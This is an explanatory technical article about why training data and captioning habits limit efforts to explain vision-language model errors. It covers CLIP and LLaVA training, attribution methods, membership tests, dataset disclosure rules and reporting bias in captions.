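# How training data and annotation limit explanations of vision-language models

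## Image-caption training and the kinds of explanation

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model trained on images paired with text. Some VLMs match pictures to descriptions, which suits them to image search, while others write about a picture they are given. In web-scale datasets, the text is mostly alt-text, the line that the maker of a web page attaches to an image. Explanations of a VLM's behaviour based on such training data therefore depend on what the alt-text mentions, omits or gets wrong.

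Given a photograph of a laptop on an otherwise bare desk, a vision-language model (VLM) may describe a keyboard beside the laptop. Researchers call this kind of error a hallucination. A common guess is that the cause is co-occurrence: laptops and keyboards appear together so often in the training data that the model reports one whenever it finds the other. This is plausible, but it answers only one of several questions we could mean by asking why the model reported a keyboard. Telling those questions apart requires knowing how the training works.

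### Learning from matched pairs

The best-known VLM for matching images to descriptions is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP represents each image or text as a list of numbers called an embedding. It is a contrastive model, which means it learns to give matching images and texts similar embeddings and mismatched ones dissimilar embeddings. One network, the image encoder, embeds the images, and another, the text encoder, embeds the texts. All the embeddings have the same length, so any image can be compared with any text. CLIP compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and decreases as the angle between them grows.

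Training works through the pairs in batches. A batch of N pairs allows N × N combinations of an image with a text, of which only N are real. The training adjusts both encoders so that the real combinations score high and the rest score low. It does so by driving down a quantity called the loss, which Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, write (in slightly different symbols) as

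$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(x_i,t_j)/\tau}}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(x_j,t_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the i-th image, $t_i$ is its text, and $s$ is the similarity of their embeddings. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The example below illustrates the formula with a batch of three pairs and invented similarities.

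| | "my new laptop" | "coffee on my desk" | "dog at the beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the laptop | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Photo of the coffee | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Photo of the dog | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The first sum runs along the rows. For the laptop photograph, the loss divides each of the three similarities by $\tau$, exponentiates the results, and computes the true caption's share of their total. At a temperature of 0.07, the starting value Radford and colleagues used, that share is 0.77. The photograph's penalty is the negative logarithm of that share, 0.26. The second sum runs down the columns and does the same for each caption among the three images. For the caption "my new laptop", the correct photograph's share is 0.90 and the penalty is 0.11. The loss is the average of all six penalties. CLIP also adjusts the temperature during training, and *It's Not a Modality Gap*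 (2024) reports that it had reached 0.01 by the end. At that value, the same similarities would give the laptop photograph's true caption a share above 0.9999.

In CLIP's contrastive training, the gradient of the loss with respect to an image's embedding is a weighted sum of the text embeddings in the batch. Training moves the image's embedding towards its own caption and away from the others. The loss doesn't directly compare images with each other or separately reward an accurate record of what a picture contains. If a photograph captioned "my new laptop" also shows a mug and a window, these matter only so far as they help distinguish that caption from the others in the batch. If the other captions are about coffee and a dog, recognising the laptop is enough. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so the model benefited from much finer distinctions, but still only between captions.

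Training therefore pushes two images with the same caption toward the same embedding, however else they differ. A laptop alone and a laptop with a keyboard beside it may both have the caption "my new laptop", which does not train the encoder to separate them. *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2023) proves that minimising a close relative of the CLIP loss amounts to factorising a table of how often each image occurs with each text. It follows that two images with the same captions in the same proportions receive identical embeddings, provided the networks are flexible enough to produce any embedding. A real encoder has to compute its embeddings from pixels, and other captions in the data do mention keyboards, so the embeddings of the two photographs will normally be close but distinguishable.

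Cai and colleagues extend the reasoning to single properties of an image. They distinguish captions that omit a property ("selection bias") from captions that alter it ("perturbation bias"). In their example, a caption describes a large black cat as red, which preserves the shape, omits the size and gets the colour wrong. Under their assumptions, the best representation keeps the shape and drops the other two. This result is only a rough guide to CLIP because the theorem concerns a simplified loss, whose minimum may differ from that of the CLIP loss, and treats an omitted property as one that no caption mentions, whereas web captions sometimes mention keyboards. Still, it suggests that in the limiting case, where captions never record a property and nothing they do record depends on it, representing that property does not help in contrastive training.

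### Adding a language model

Unlike CLIP, a generative VLM can write a sentence about a keyboard, because it is a language model that receives image features. According to *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025), the most common design connects a vision encoder such as CLIP's to a large language model through a bridge module, or connector.

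Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, describe a simple and well-documented case, LLaVA. Its image encoder comes from CLIP, already trained, and its language model, Vicuna, had until then handled only text. The connector is a single matrix that converts image features into vectors of the size that the language model uses for words. Training then has two stages:

- **Connecting.** The encoder and the language model stay frozen, and only the connector changes. The data are 595,000 image-caption pairs. Each becomes a short exchange in which an instruction requests a brief description and the correct answer is the original caption.
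- **Instruction tuning.** The connector and the language model both change, while the encoder stays frozen. The data are 158,000 examples of conversation, detailed description and reasoning about images.

Both stages use the ordinary objective of a language model, which is to raise the probability of the correct answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time:

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{image},\text{instruction}) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} p(a_k\mid \text{image},\text{instruction},a_{<k})$$

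Each answer token $a_k$ depends on the image, the instruction and the preceding answer tokens $a_{<k}$, and the loss is computed only on the answer tokens. This complicates the keyboard question, because the model can predict "keyboard" from the word "laptop" earlier in the description as well as from the photograph.

Liu and colleagues generated the instruction data with a version of GPT-4 that accepted only text. They gave it people's captions for a photograph and a list of the objects in it, with bounding-box coordinates to show where each one was. GPT-4 then wrote questions and answers as if it were looking at the picture. If it ever mentioned a keyboard in a desk scene only because one was likely to be there, the training treated the keyboard as correct. The image's only supervision is again the text that comes with it, and at this stage GPT-4 wrote that text without seeing the image.

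Later developers have followed the same outline with different details. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA-1.5 by replacing the matrix with a two-layer network and adding question-answering datasets from academic research. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the typical sequence as encoder training, connector training, instruction tuning and finally reinforcement learning. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training the connector alone on 67 billion tokens, then all parts together on about a trillion. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) also describes training the connecting parts alone first, whereas *Molmo2* (2026) reports training all parameters from the captioning stage onward.

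These choices affect which training stages could have caused a failure. LLaVA's encoder never changes after CLIP's training, so if its features fail to separate a laptop alone from a laptop with a keyboard, the failure arose in CLIP's training. In Qwen3-VL or Molmo2, the later data could have caused or corrected the same failure. Some developers now introduce images while the language model is still in its own pre-training, which makes the stages harder to separate. All of this comes from published recipes and is not evidence about the closed frontier models of 2026, whose developers may no longer follow this pattern.

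### Three kinds of explanation

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) sort explanations of a model's output by whether they attribute it to the input, the model's internal components or its training data. They argue that the methods have more in common than their separate literatures suggest. Most assign scores by removing or altering something, computing a gradient, or fitting a simple linear model. The methods differ in what they score, and therefore in which questions they can answer.

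**Input attribution** scores the parts of the input. (Zhang and colleagues call it feature attribution, but "feature" is also a common word for things inside a model.) The simplest procedure covers a patch of the image with a grey square and measures the change in the output, which here is the probability of the word "keyboard" at that point in the description. If the probability falls sharply when the laptop is covered, the model was using the laptop as evidence. If it falls sharply when a dark strip along the edge of the desk is covered, the model probably mistook the strip for a keyboard. If no patch makes much difference, the model may be predicting the word from the earlier words of the description alone. These results help distinguish different mistakes, but they don't explain why the model would treat a laptop as evidence of a separate keyboard.

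**Component attribution** scores internal parts such as neurons, attention heads and layers. An investigator might look for an internal feature that is active when a keyboard is in view, for example with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a few features from a large dictionary. If the feature is active on the laptop photograph, the investigator can check whether suppressing it removes the word "keyboard" from the output. This could establish whether the image encoder already represents a keyboard or the language model adds one afterwards, but not where the feature came from.

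**Training data attribution** estimates how much particular training examples changed a particular output. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) evaluates such methods by whether they can predict the effect of training the model on a different subset of the data. For the keyboard, the direct test would be to remove some of the captions that mention laptops and keyboards together, retrain the model and look at the description again. Retraining for every candidate example takes far too much computation, so practical methods, such as influence functions, estimate the effect. A good answer would list the examples whose removal would have made the word "keyboard" less probable.

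A list of the highest-scoring training examples can mislead even when every score on it is right. If thousands of captions each contributed a little, removing any one would change almost nothing, and the top ten would wrongly suggest that a few captions were responsible. LLaVA also has at least four bodies of training data: the language model's text, CLIP's pairs, the connector's captions and the instruction data. Searching one of them does not rule out the others. The co-occurrence guess is also an explanation from training data, but it attributes the cause to a statistic of the whole dataset rather than to particular examples. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) studies claims of that form.

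Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* that research on the visual evidence behind a prediction is rarely combined with research on influential training examples. They add that a method which identifies an influential training image treats that image as a single unit. Such a method could show that a certain photograph of an office contributed to the false keyboard, but not whether the influence came from the keyboard in the photograph, the laptop beside it or a word in the caption.

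### Two ways the data limit an explanation

Training data limit all of these explanations because the data both shape what the model learned and supply the words and labels people use to describe what it learned.

To claim that an internal feature responds to keyboards, an investigator needs a probe dataset, which here is a set of images labelled according to whether they contain keyboards. Lin and colleagues name the need for labelled data as part of the main drawback of linear probing, which trains a simple classifier on a model's activations to find out what they encode. The training set poses a similar problem. An investigator who wants to count laptops without keyboards will probably search the captions, but people seldom mention in a caption what is absent from the image.

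Even the word "keyboard" is ambiguous, because laptops have built-in keyboards. A caption that reads "laptop keyboard" probably refers to the built-in keys, so it isn't evidence that separate keyboards appear next to laptops. A count of words that occur together would still include it as support for the co-occurrence guess. If the annotators of a probe dataset also labelled built-in keys as keyboards, a feature named "keyboard" might respond to any grid of keys. The model's error would then look less like inventing an object and more like putting a real one in the wrong place. The choice between these two accounts would depend partly on a labelling rule that readers of the explanation may never learn.

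An omission in the captions can limit both what a model learns and what an investigator can find out about its training data. If captions leave out keyboards, the model gets little training signal about them and the investigator has no record of them to search. Where the images are public, the investigator can relabel them under a better rule, which improves the description but does not change the model. Filling a gap in what the model learned takes further training. In principle, a model may also have learned to separate images by a feature that no dataset labels. Its behaviour then has a cause in the data, but investigators have no ready name for it.

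## Finding out what a model was trained on

An investigator can trace the false keyboard only to data they can examine, so they start by listing every dataset used to train the model, including those behind parts that its developers took from elsewhere. The table below lists these datasets for LLaVA-1.5. "Available" means that anyone can obtain the actual examples, "partly available" means that some of the examples are missing, and "undisclosed" means that outsiders have at most a description.

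| Part of LLaVA-1.5 | Training data | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder (OpenAI's CLIP) | 400 million image-text pairs | Undisclosed |
| Language model (Vicuna, built on Meta's Llama 2) | Llama 2's text, then conversations that ChatGPT users shared | Undisclosed |
| Connector | 558,000 image-caption pairs | Available |
| Instruction tuning | 665,000 samples, including generated conversations and academic question-answering sets | Available |

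Liu and colleagues write that LLaVA-1.5 uses only public data, but their count of 1.2 million examples covers only the last two rows. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) also lists LLaVA-1.5 among models with publicly available data, which is fair for a study that repeats the instruction tuning. That description would mislead someone investigating the keyboard, because LLaVA's image encoder was trained only on the data in the first row.

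Radford and colleagues report that they gathered CLIP's training pairs by searching public internet sources for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, keeping up to 20,000 pairs per query. The query list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, so it almost certainly included "laptop" and "keyboard". But they don't name the sources, and the cap is a poor guide to how many captions contain a given word. The 400 million pairs average only 800 per query, and a caption found through one query may contain the words of several others. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how many captions mention a laptop, let alone how many also mention a keyboard.

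When the data for a training stage is public, researchers can test explanations of a model's behavior by changing that data and retraining. The original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, and Liu and colleagues blamed a lack of such questions in its training data. When they added VQA-v2, a public set of questions with short answers, the model's score on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions about images, rose from 809.6 to 1197.0. Adding an instruction to answer in a word or phrase raised it to 1323.8. VQA-v2 contains much besides yes/no questions, so the gain fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Anyone with the same data can repeat the experiment or try a narrower one.

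### Gaps in open data

The largest open image-text datasets come from LAION, a non-profit. The datasheet for *LAION-5B* describes it as an open dataset for training models like CLIP, in contrast to OpenAI's private one. *Reproducible Scaling Laws* (2023) reports 407 million pairs in LAION-400M, an earlier release, and 2.3 billion in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B.

LAION distributes captions with links to the images, and some of those links no longer work. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used a copy collected in September 2022. It held 375,689,394 pairs, or 90.7% of the original, with about 38 million missing. The captions remain when an image disappears, so broken links have little effect on word counts. They matter more for relabeling the images, for instance to find keyboards that the captions don't mention.

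Girrbach and colleagues consider their copy large enough for general conclusions. That is reasonable for statistics of the whole dataset, although the missing images are probably not a random sample, since a shop may delete a photograph when it stops selling the product. The missing images are a more serious problem when explaining a single output, because the photograph that mattered may be among them. A model's developers also downloaded the images on a different date, so their copy and the investigator's will each contain images the other lacks.

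LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in it. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, with the known links removed. The removals are far too few to affect most statistics, but an investigator should still record which version a model's developers used.

Among generative VLMs, the Molmo family from the Allen Institute for AI comes close to full openness. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) presented the first of these models, with open weights and data. *Molmo2* followed in January 2026 with its training data, weights and code, but checking each training stage still reveals gaps. Two of the three Molmo2 models use Qwen3 language models, whose developer, Alibaba, has not released their training text. The third uses OLMo, a fully open language model. All three also start from a pretrained image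 encoder, whose training data an investigator has to look up separately.

A training example doesn't always show where its content came from. Molmo2's data includes 140,000 question-answer pairs about videos. People wrote the questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed language model, drafted the answers from machine-written captions. Annotators then accepted or refined each answer. If an answer mentioned a keyboard that wasn't in the video, an investigator who found that answer might still not know whether the captioner, Claude or the annotator had introduced the error.

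### Substituting public data

When the training data for one part of a model are closed, researchers can replace that part with one trained on public data and retrain the model. Qu and Xie rebuilt LLaVA-1.5 around a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to compare its answers with the captions its encoder was trained on. Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLVLM-MIA*, built a similar model, OpenCLIP-LLaVA, whose encoder was trained on 2.32 billion LAION image-text pairs. They indexed a digital fingerprint of every training image so they could check whether a particular file was in the data. They describe every component as trained on public data, but the language model is still Vicuna, so their records cover all the training images but not all the training text.

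OpenCLIP-LLaVA is a different model from LLaVA-1.5, so conclusions about it carry over to LLaVA-1.5 only by analogy. It scores higher on two of four benchmarks and lower on the other two, including MM-Vet (21.7 against 32.9). Its encoder is also smaller, so the data are not the only difference. If it too reported a keyboard beside the lone laptop, an investigator could search LAION for the cause and might argue that OpenAI's pairs had a similar effect. But the two models share their instruction data and the Vicuna language model, and either of these could cause the error in both models. LAION also isn't fully independent of LLaVA-1.5, because its makers used OpenAI's CLIP to filter the pairs.

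### Testing for membership

A membership test estimates whether a particular example was in a model's training set. Researchers usually report its accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen training example (a member) scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients*, introduce a test called GradAudit. It uses the gradient of the model's loss on an example, which gives the direction in which training on that example would move the weights. Their premise is that, once training is over, the gradients of members are more alike than those of outsiders. The auditor needs the model's weights and a reference set of confirmed members and outsiders. GradAudit cuts the gradient matrices of the last few layers into rows and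 columns, and averages each slice over the confirmed members. It then keeps the set $K$ of slices on which members resemble that average clearly more than outsiders do. The score of a new example $x$ is its mean cosine similarity to the averages:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\cos\left(g_k(x),\,\bar g_k\right)$$

Here $g_k(x)$ is slice $k$ of the example's gradient and $\bar g_k$ is the average for confirmed members.

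GradAudit's AUROC ranged from 63.7% to 92.7% across seven combinations of model and dataset. The highest was for Qwen2-VL fine-tuned on 1,000 fashion examples, where using the loss alone gave 90.9%. Results on pre-training data were mostly weaker, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the model forgetting early examples. For LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA, GradAudit identified 13.5% of training examples at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of other examples. In a test of 1,000 candidates that included 100 training examples, that would mean about 14 correct flags and 45 false ones.

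GradAudit suits VLMs in one respect. Contrastive training uses the pairing of images and captions, and GradAudit responds to that pairing, not just to a familiar image or sentence. In an experiment on BLIP, a model that matches images with texts, it distinguished true training pairs from shuffled pairs of the same images and captions with an AUROC of 85.5%.

Zhu and colleagues also applied GradAudit to 810 captioned frames from Studio Ghibli films and estimated that 88% were in Qwen2-VL's training data. Two older tests gave estimates of 51% and 43%. The researchers conclude that the older tests underestimate the share, but nobody outside the developer knows the true figure, and GradAudit could just as well be overestimating it.

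*FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2026) tests whether an example was in a model's training data, using the model's loss on the example but not its gradients. The method alters the example's text in 24 ways, by masking, removing, repeating or swapping words, and records how the loss changes. The researchers fine-tune a model on known data, then train a small neural network to recognise the loss changes typical of examples the model was trained on. The average AUROC for image models was 88.7%, but it fell to 65.8% when the network was trained on one Qwen model and tested on a Gemma model. These figures come from fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, so they don't establish that FiMMIA can detect pre-training data.

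High scores on older membership-inference benchmarks are suspect because the images used in training often differ from the other images in ways unrelated to training. In one widely used set of Flickr photographs, the images not used in training are newer. Emelyanov and colleagues trained a classifier on basic image statistics, without querying any VLM, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 99.1%. The best published attack on the same set had reached 94.2%.

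Miyamoto and colleagues removed most of this difference by choosing outsiders from similar sources and the same period. For each training stage of OpenCLIP-LLaVA, they took 1,000 members and 1,000 outsiders, then ran ten versions of existing tests that use the model's output probabilities. AUROC ranged from 40.7% to 52.7%, which is about chance or worse. They did not try methods that use gradients, so these results don't refute GradAudit. But given these results, an investigator who can see only a closed model's outputs should not rely on such tests to establish what the model was trained on.

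Even a perfect membership test, which determines whether an example was in the training data, would not explain why a model described a keyboard that wasn't in the image. The test's score depends on the model and the candidate example, not on the output under investigation. A photograph captioned "laptop and keyboard on my desk" would get the same score whether or not the model invented a keyboard. Even if the photograph was in the training data, its effect may have been negligible among thousands of similar pairs, or later training may have erased it. To show that the photograph caused the output, an investigator needs evidence that the output would have been different if the model had been trained without it.

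### Attribution without full access

Most training data attribution methods require the model's weights. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider without the weights could compute attribution scores on a proxy model trained on the same training set. The proxy's scores approximated the target's well when both models belonged to the same architecture family, even if they differed in size. The approximation failed when the proxy had the wrong architecture, even when the researchers trained it to imitate the target's outputs.

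Scores from untrained models were also informative. This reduces the compute needed for attribution, but it also suggests that the scores partly measure how similar examples are to each other, regardless of what the model has learned from them.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an outsider has the entire training set but not the model. LLaVA-1.5 presents the opposite problem, because CLIP's weights are public and its training data are not. For a closed frontier model in 2026, an outsider normally has neither the model nor the training data. Zhang and colleagues defend their assumption partly by pointing to new transparency laws, such as the EU's AI Act, so it matters how much disclosure those laws require.

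### What developers must disclose

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The duty began in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. According to the Act's recitals, the summary should be broad in scope but need not be technically detailed. Under the European Commission's template, providers name the large public datasets they used and describe other sources more generally. For material scraped from the web, they list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, though small companies may list fewer.

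California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary covers, among other things, the sources or owners of the data, the kinds of data, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers may give the number of data points as a general range.

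Neither summary is detailed enough to trace a behaviour to the training data. Both could help an investigator fill in the list of datasets and then try to obtain any public ones that are named. But a list of domains contains no images or captions, so an investigator cannot use it to count how often laptops appeared with keyboards or to run an attribution method. Radford and colleagues already report the size of CLIP's dataset, the kind of material in it and how it was collected, but these details don't show how often laptops appeared with keyboards either.

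## Checking what captions leave out

A search of public captions for laptops without keyboards will find few examples, because people seldom mention what a picture lacks. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for the systematic omission of obvious or irrelevant information. This bias also affects ordinary text. The phrase "people murder" is more likely to appear in written English than "people breathe" because everybody knows that people breathe.

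Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that reporting bias helps explain why VLMs are weak at judging positions, counting, understanding negation, and telling what comes before or after an event.

### Why people leave things out

The argument starts from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in 1975 that people in conversation follow four unstated maxims. Under the maxim of Quantity, speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Under Quality, they say only what they have grounds to believe. The other two are to be relevant and to be clear.

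A caption writer who follows these maxims will avoid the language that a model needs for the four skills. "A cat left of a dog" may be accurate, but it leaves unclear whose left is meant and gives the arrangement an importance it probably doesn't have. Most people would write "a cat and a dog". "Six cats" takes more effort to write than "a group of cats" and rarely tells readers anything they want to know. A writer captioning a photograph of a boy throwing a ball doesn't need to add that the ball will come down afterwards. As for negation, a writer has no reason to mention any one of the countless things a picture doesn't show.

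The maxims also predict exceptions. People do report a count, a position or an absence when it answers a question the reader is likely to have. Someone selling a second-hand computer might well write "keyboard not included". Someone writing a general-purpose caption has no such question to answer.

### How rare the words are

Kamath and colleagues tested the prediction on four bodies of text: the captions in LAION-2B, the full training data of LLaVA-1.5 and of Molmo, and the captions in COCO, a set of about 120,000 photographs that paid annotators described. They searched each for a short list of keywords:

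- **Spatial:** "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of".
- **Counting:** the numbers from two to ten, as words or digits.
- **Negation:** "not" and "n't".
- **Temporal:** "before" and "after".

Many matches, such as "jeans under $25", have nothing to do with the skill. The researchers therefore drew 100 matches for each skill in each body of text and checked by hand whether the words expressed the skill and described something visible in the image. "Keyboard not included" could fail this check, since the photograph may show the keyboard. Multiplying the keyword rate by the share that passed gives the estimated true rate. Each cell in the table below gives the keyword rate followed by the estimated true rate, as percentages.

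| Skill | LAION-2B | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.3 → 0.1 | 3.7 → 3.7 | 5.8 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.2 |
| Counting | 8.8 → 1.7 | 10.8 → 10.4 | 12.4 → 6.0 | 28.8 → 16.8 |
| Negation | 0.8 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 5.2 → 1.4 | 6.0 → 3.2 |
| Temporal | 0.9 → 0.2 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 1.7 → 0.6 | 2.9 → 0.3 |

The rates for LAION-2B are low, but 0.1% of 2.3 billion captions is still 2.3 million. Whether that is enough depends on how much a model learns from each example. Kamath and colleagues point out that "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions, and that black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour. "Before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so seeing an example of one does little to help a model learn the other.

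LLaVA-1.5's counting rate halves under the hand check, partly because GPT-4 wrote many of the captions and got counts wrong.

The 0.1% figure is probably too low for negation in general, because the published keywords don't include "no" or "without". The search would miss a caption such as "a sofa without cushions". Kamath and colleagues say they looked through samples for keywords they had missed, and their list does match their benchmark, which uses "not". Although the exact rate is uncertain, earlier research on LAION-400M gives good support for the scarcity itself. *Rethinking Prompting Strategies for Multi-Label Recognition with Partial Annotations* (2024) reports that negative captions are scarce there, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) also looks for the cause of CLIP's trouble with negation in the data.

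### How models score on the omitted skills

Kamath and colleagues then adapted four existing benchmarks to test the skills. For negation, they cropped 800 objects from photographs and paired each with four captions of the form "a photo of a chair that is not wooden". One caption was correct, and the other three denied something true of the object. The spatial test has 412 questions, the counting test 507 and the temporal test 200. The table below shows the percentage of correct answers. Its CLIP models are OpenCLIP versions trained on LAION.

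| Model | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 (larger) | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.6 | 47.3 | 33.4 | 72.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

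Pairs of expert annotators got everything right.

CLIP ViT-B/32's 11.5% on negation is more informative than a score near 25% would be. A model that couldn't recognise the attributes would get about a quarter right by chance, whereas one that recognises them but ignores "not" would nearly always be wrong, because it would pick one of the three captions that name an attribute the object has. Kamath and colleagues confirmed that CLIP does the latter by showing that its score on negated attributes is roughly 100 minus its score on recognising the same attributes.

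Open models trained on more examples of a skill tend to score better on it. True counting makes up nearly three times as large a share of Molmo's data as of LLaVA-1.5's, and Molmo counts much better. But the two models differ in other ways, and Molmo also learned from coordinates that mark where objects are, which the audit leaves out. The two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 share their image-text training data, yet the larger scores 24 points higher on spatial questions and 5 points lower on negation, so the frequency of a skill in the data can't fully explain the scores.

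The closed models that Kamath and colleagues tested date from 2024, so their scores are no guide to the frontier models of 2026. More recent work still finds the problem in the original CLIP and in tasks that ask a model to describe what is missing. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, tested OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 on multiple-choice questions about COCO photographs. It scored 69.1% when the correct answer was an ordinary positive caption and 6.8% when the correct answer contained only a negation, where guessing would score 25%. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, asked generative models to describe which safety measures a scene lacks, and report that current models struggle. This task is harder than choosing among four captions, so the results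 can't show how far the older scores have improved.

### Whether more of the same data helps

Since 2.3 million examples may be too few, Kamath and colleagues tested whether larger datasets help. They fitted curves to the error rates of 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion LAION pairs. Error on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, falls steeply as training compute grows, but error on the spatial and temporal tests doesn't fall. Error on counting falls, though reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more compute. Error on negation falls very slightly and stays around 87%.

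Kamath and colleagues conclude that scale can't overcome reporting bias, because people's captioning habits stay the same no matter how many captions a developer collects. They acknowledge that the curves might not stay flat at much larger scales. All 32 models also share both a training objective and a source of captions, so the objective could explain the flat curves as well as reporting bias does.

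Captions in other languages might fill the gap if their writers mentioned different things. Kamath and colleagues tested a CLIP ViT-B/32 whose training data included translated non-English captions. Compared with the model trained on English captions, it was worse at spatial questions (27.4% against 30.6%), temporal questions (51.5% against 58.5%) and counting (23.3% against 43.4%), and a little better at negation (15.5% against 11.5%). They infer that speakers of all languages omit the same things. The scores don't support so broad a conclusion, and the counting test favours models trained on LAION because its images came from there. Running the keyword audit on the translated captions would be a more direct test, since it checks what they say without relying on a model.

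### Asking annotators for what they omit

If people leave these things out because nobody asked for them, they should include them when asked. Kamath and colleagues paid participants to caption 100 COCO photographs under one of four sets of instructions: COCO's, LLaVA-1.5's, those for PixMo (Molmo's own captions), and a new set that asked for all four skills. Captions had to be at least eight words long, with no upper limit.

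Under COCO's instructions, 8 of the 100 captions contained true spatial language, 23 a count, 2 a negation and 2 a temporal relation. PixMo's instructions ask for counts and positions, and with them counts rose to 43 captions and spatial language to 21, but only one caption mentioned time. With the new instructions, negation rose to 52 captions and temporal language to 44. The photographs were the same throughout, so they can't explain the difference. The results with the new instructions also show that negation and time are not too hard to put into a caption.

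Asking for longer captions was not enough, because people wrote more of what they already tended to write. When participants had to write at least 50 words under the COCO instructions, spatial language and counting roughly doubled, to 10 and 25 out of 50 captions respectively, but no caption contained a negation or a temporal relation.

Captioners told to mention absences must still choose among countless possibilities. Jiang and colleagues criticise earlier negation datasets for listing trivial ones, such as a basketball that isn't in the scene. Their own captions describe missing safety equipment, such as a guard on an angle grinder or a nearby fire extinguisher. In Grice's terms, the purpose of the caption determines which absences are relevant. The 12,118 captions average 32 words, including 3.5 negation words. GPT-4o drafted the lists of missing items and people reviewed the results,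 so the dataset shows that useful absences can be selected with a purpose in mind, but not that people would report them unprompted.

Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect a large training set under their new instructions, so they tested a substitute. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share their instructions had produced. The extra counting examples came from TallyQA, an existing set of counting questions. They also fine-tuned a control model on the same number of ordinary LLaVA examples, 6.9% of which involved counting.

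The original model scored 49.8% on the counting benchmark, the control 50.7% and the model with more counting data 54.4%. That last model gained 3.7 points over the control, or about 19 of the 507 questions, with more than five times the share of counting data. On a test of that size, each score has a standard error of about two points from chance variation in the sample of questions. The result is in the direction Kamath and colleagues predicted, but it's weak evidence that better captions would fix counting, and the experiment didn't test negation.

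### Information imbalance

Grice's maxims explain why captions are incomplete. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, studied how incomplete captions affect a contrastive model. They use the term "information imbalance" for cases where an image contains much that its caption doesn't mention. CLIP's image encoder has to produce an output that matches the caption without receiving the caption as input. A photograph of a desk might be captioned "my new laptop", "home office" or "tidy at last", and the encoder has no way to determine which. It therefore does best when it represents most strongly whatever captions usually mention, typically the main object.

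Schrodi and colleagues trace two known peculiarities of contrastive models to this. One is **object bias**, the tendency of objects to influence an embedding more than attributes such as colour do. They measure it in images as

$$\text{bias}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\underset{\text{objects}}{\text{mean}}\left(s^{+}-s^{-}\right)-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\underset{\text{attributes}}{\text{mean}}\left(s^{+}-s^{-}\right)$$

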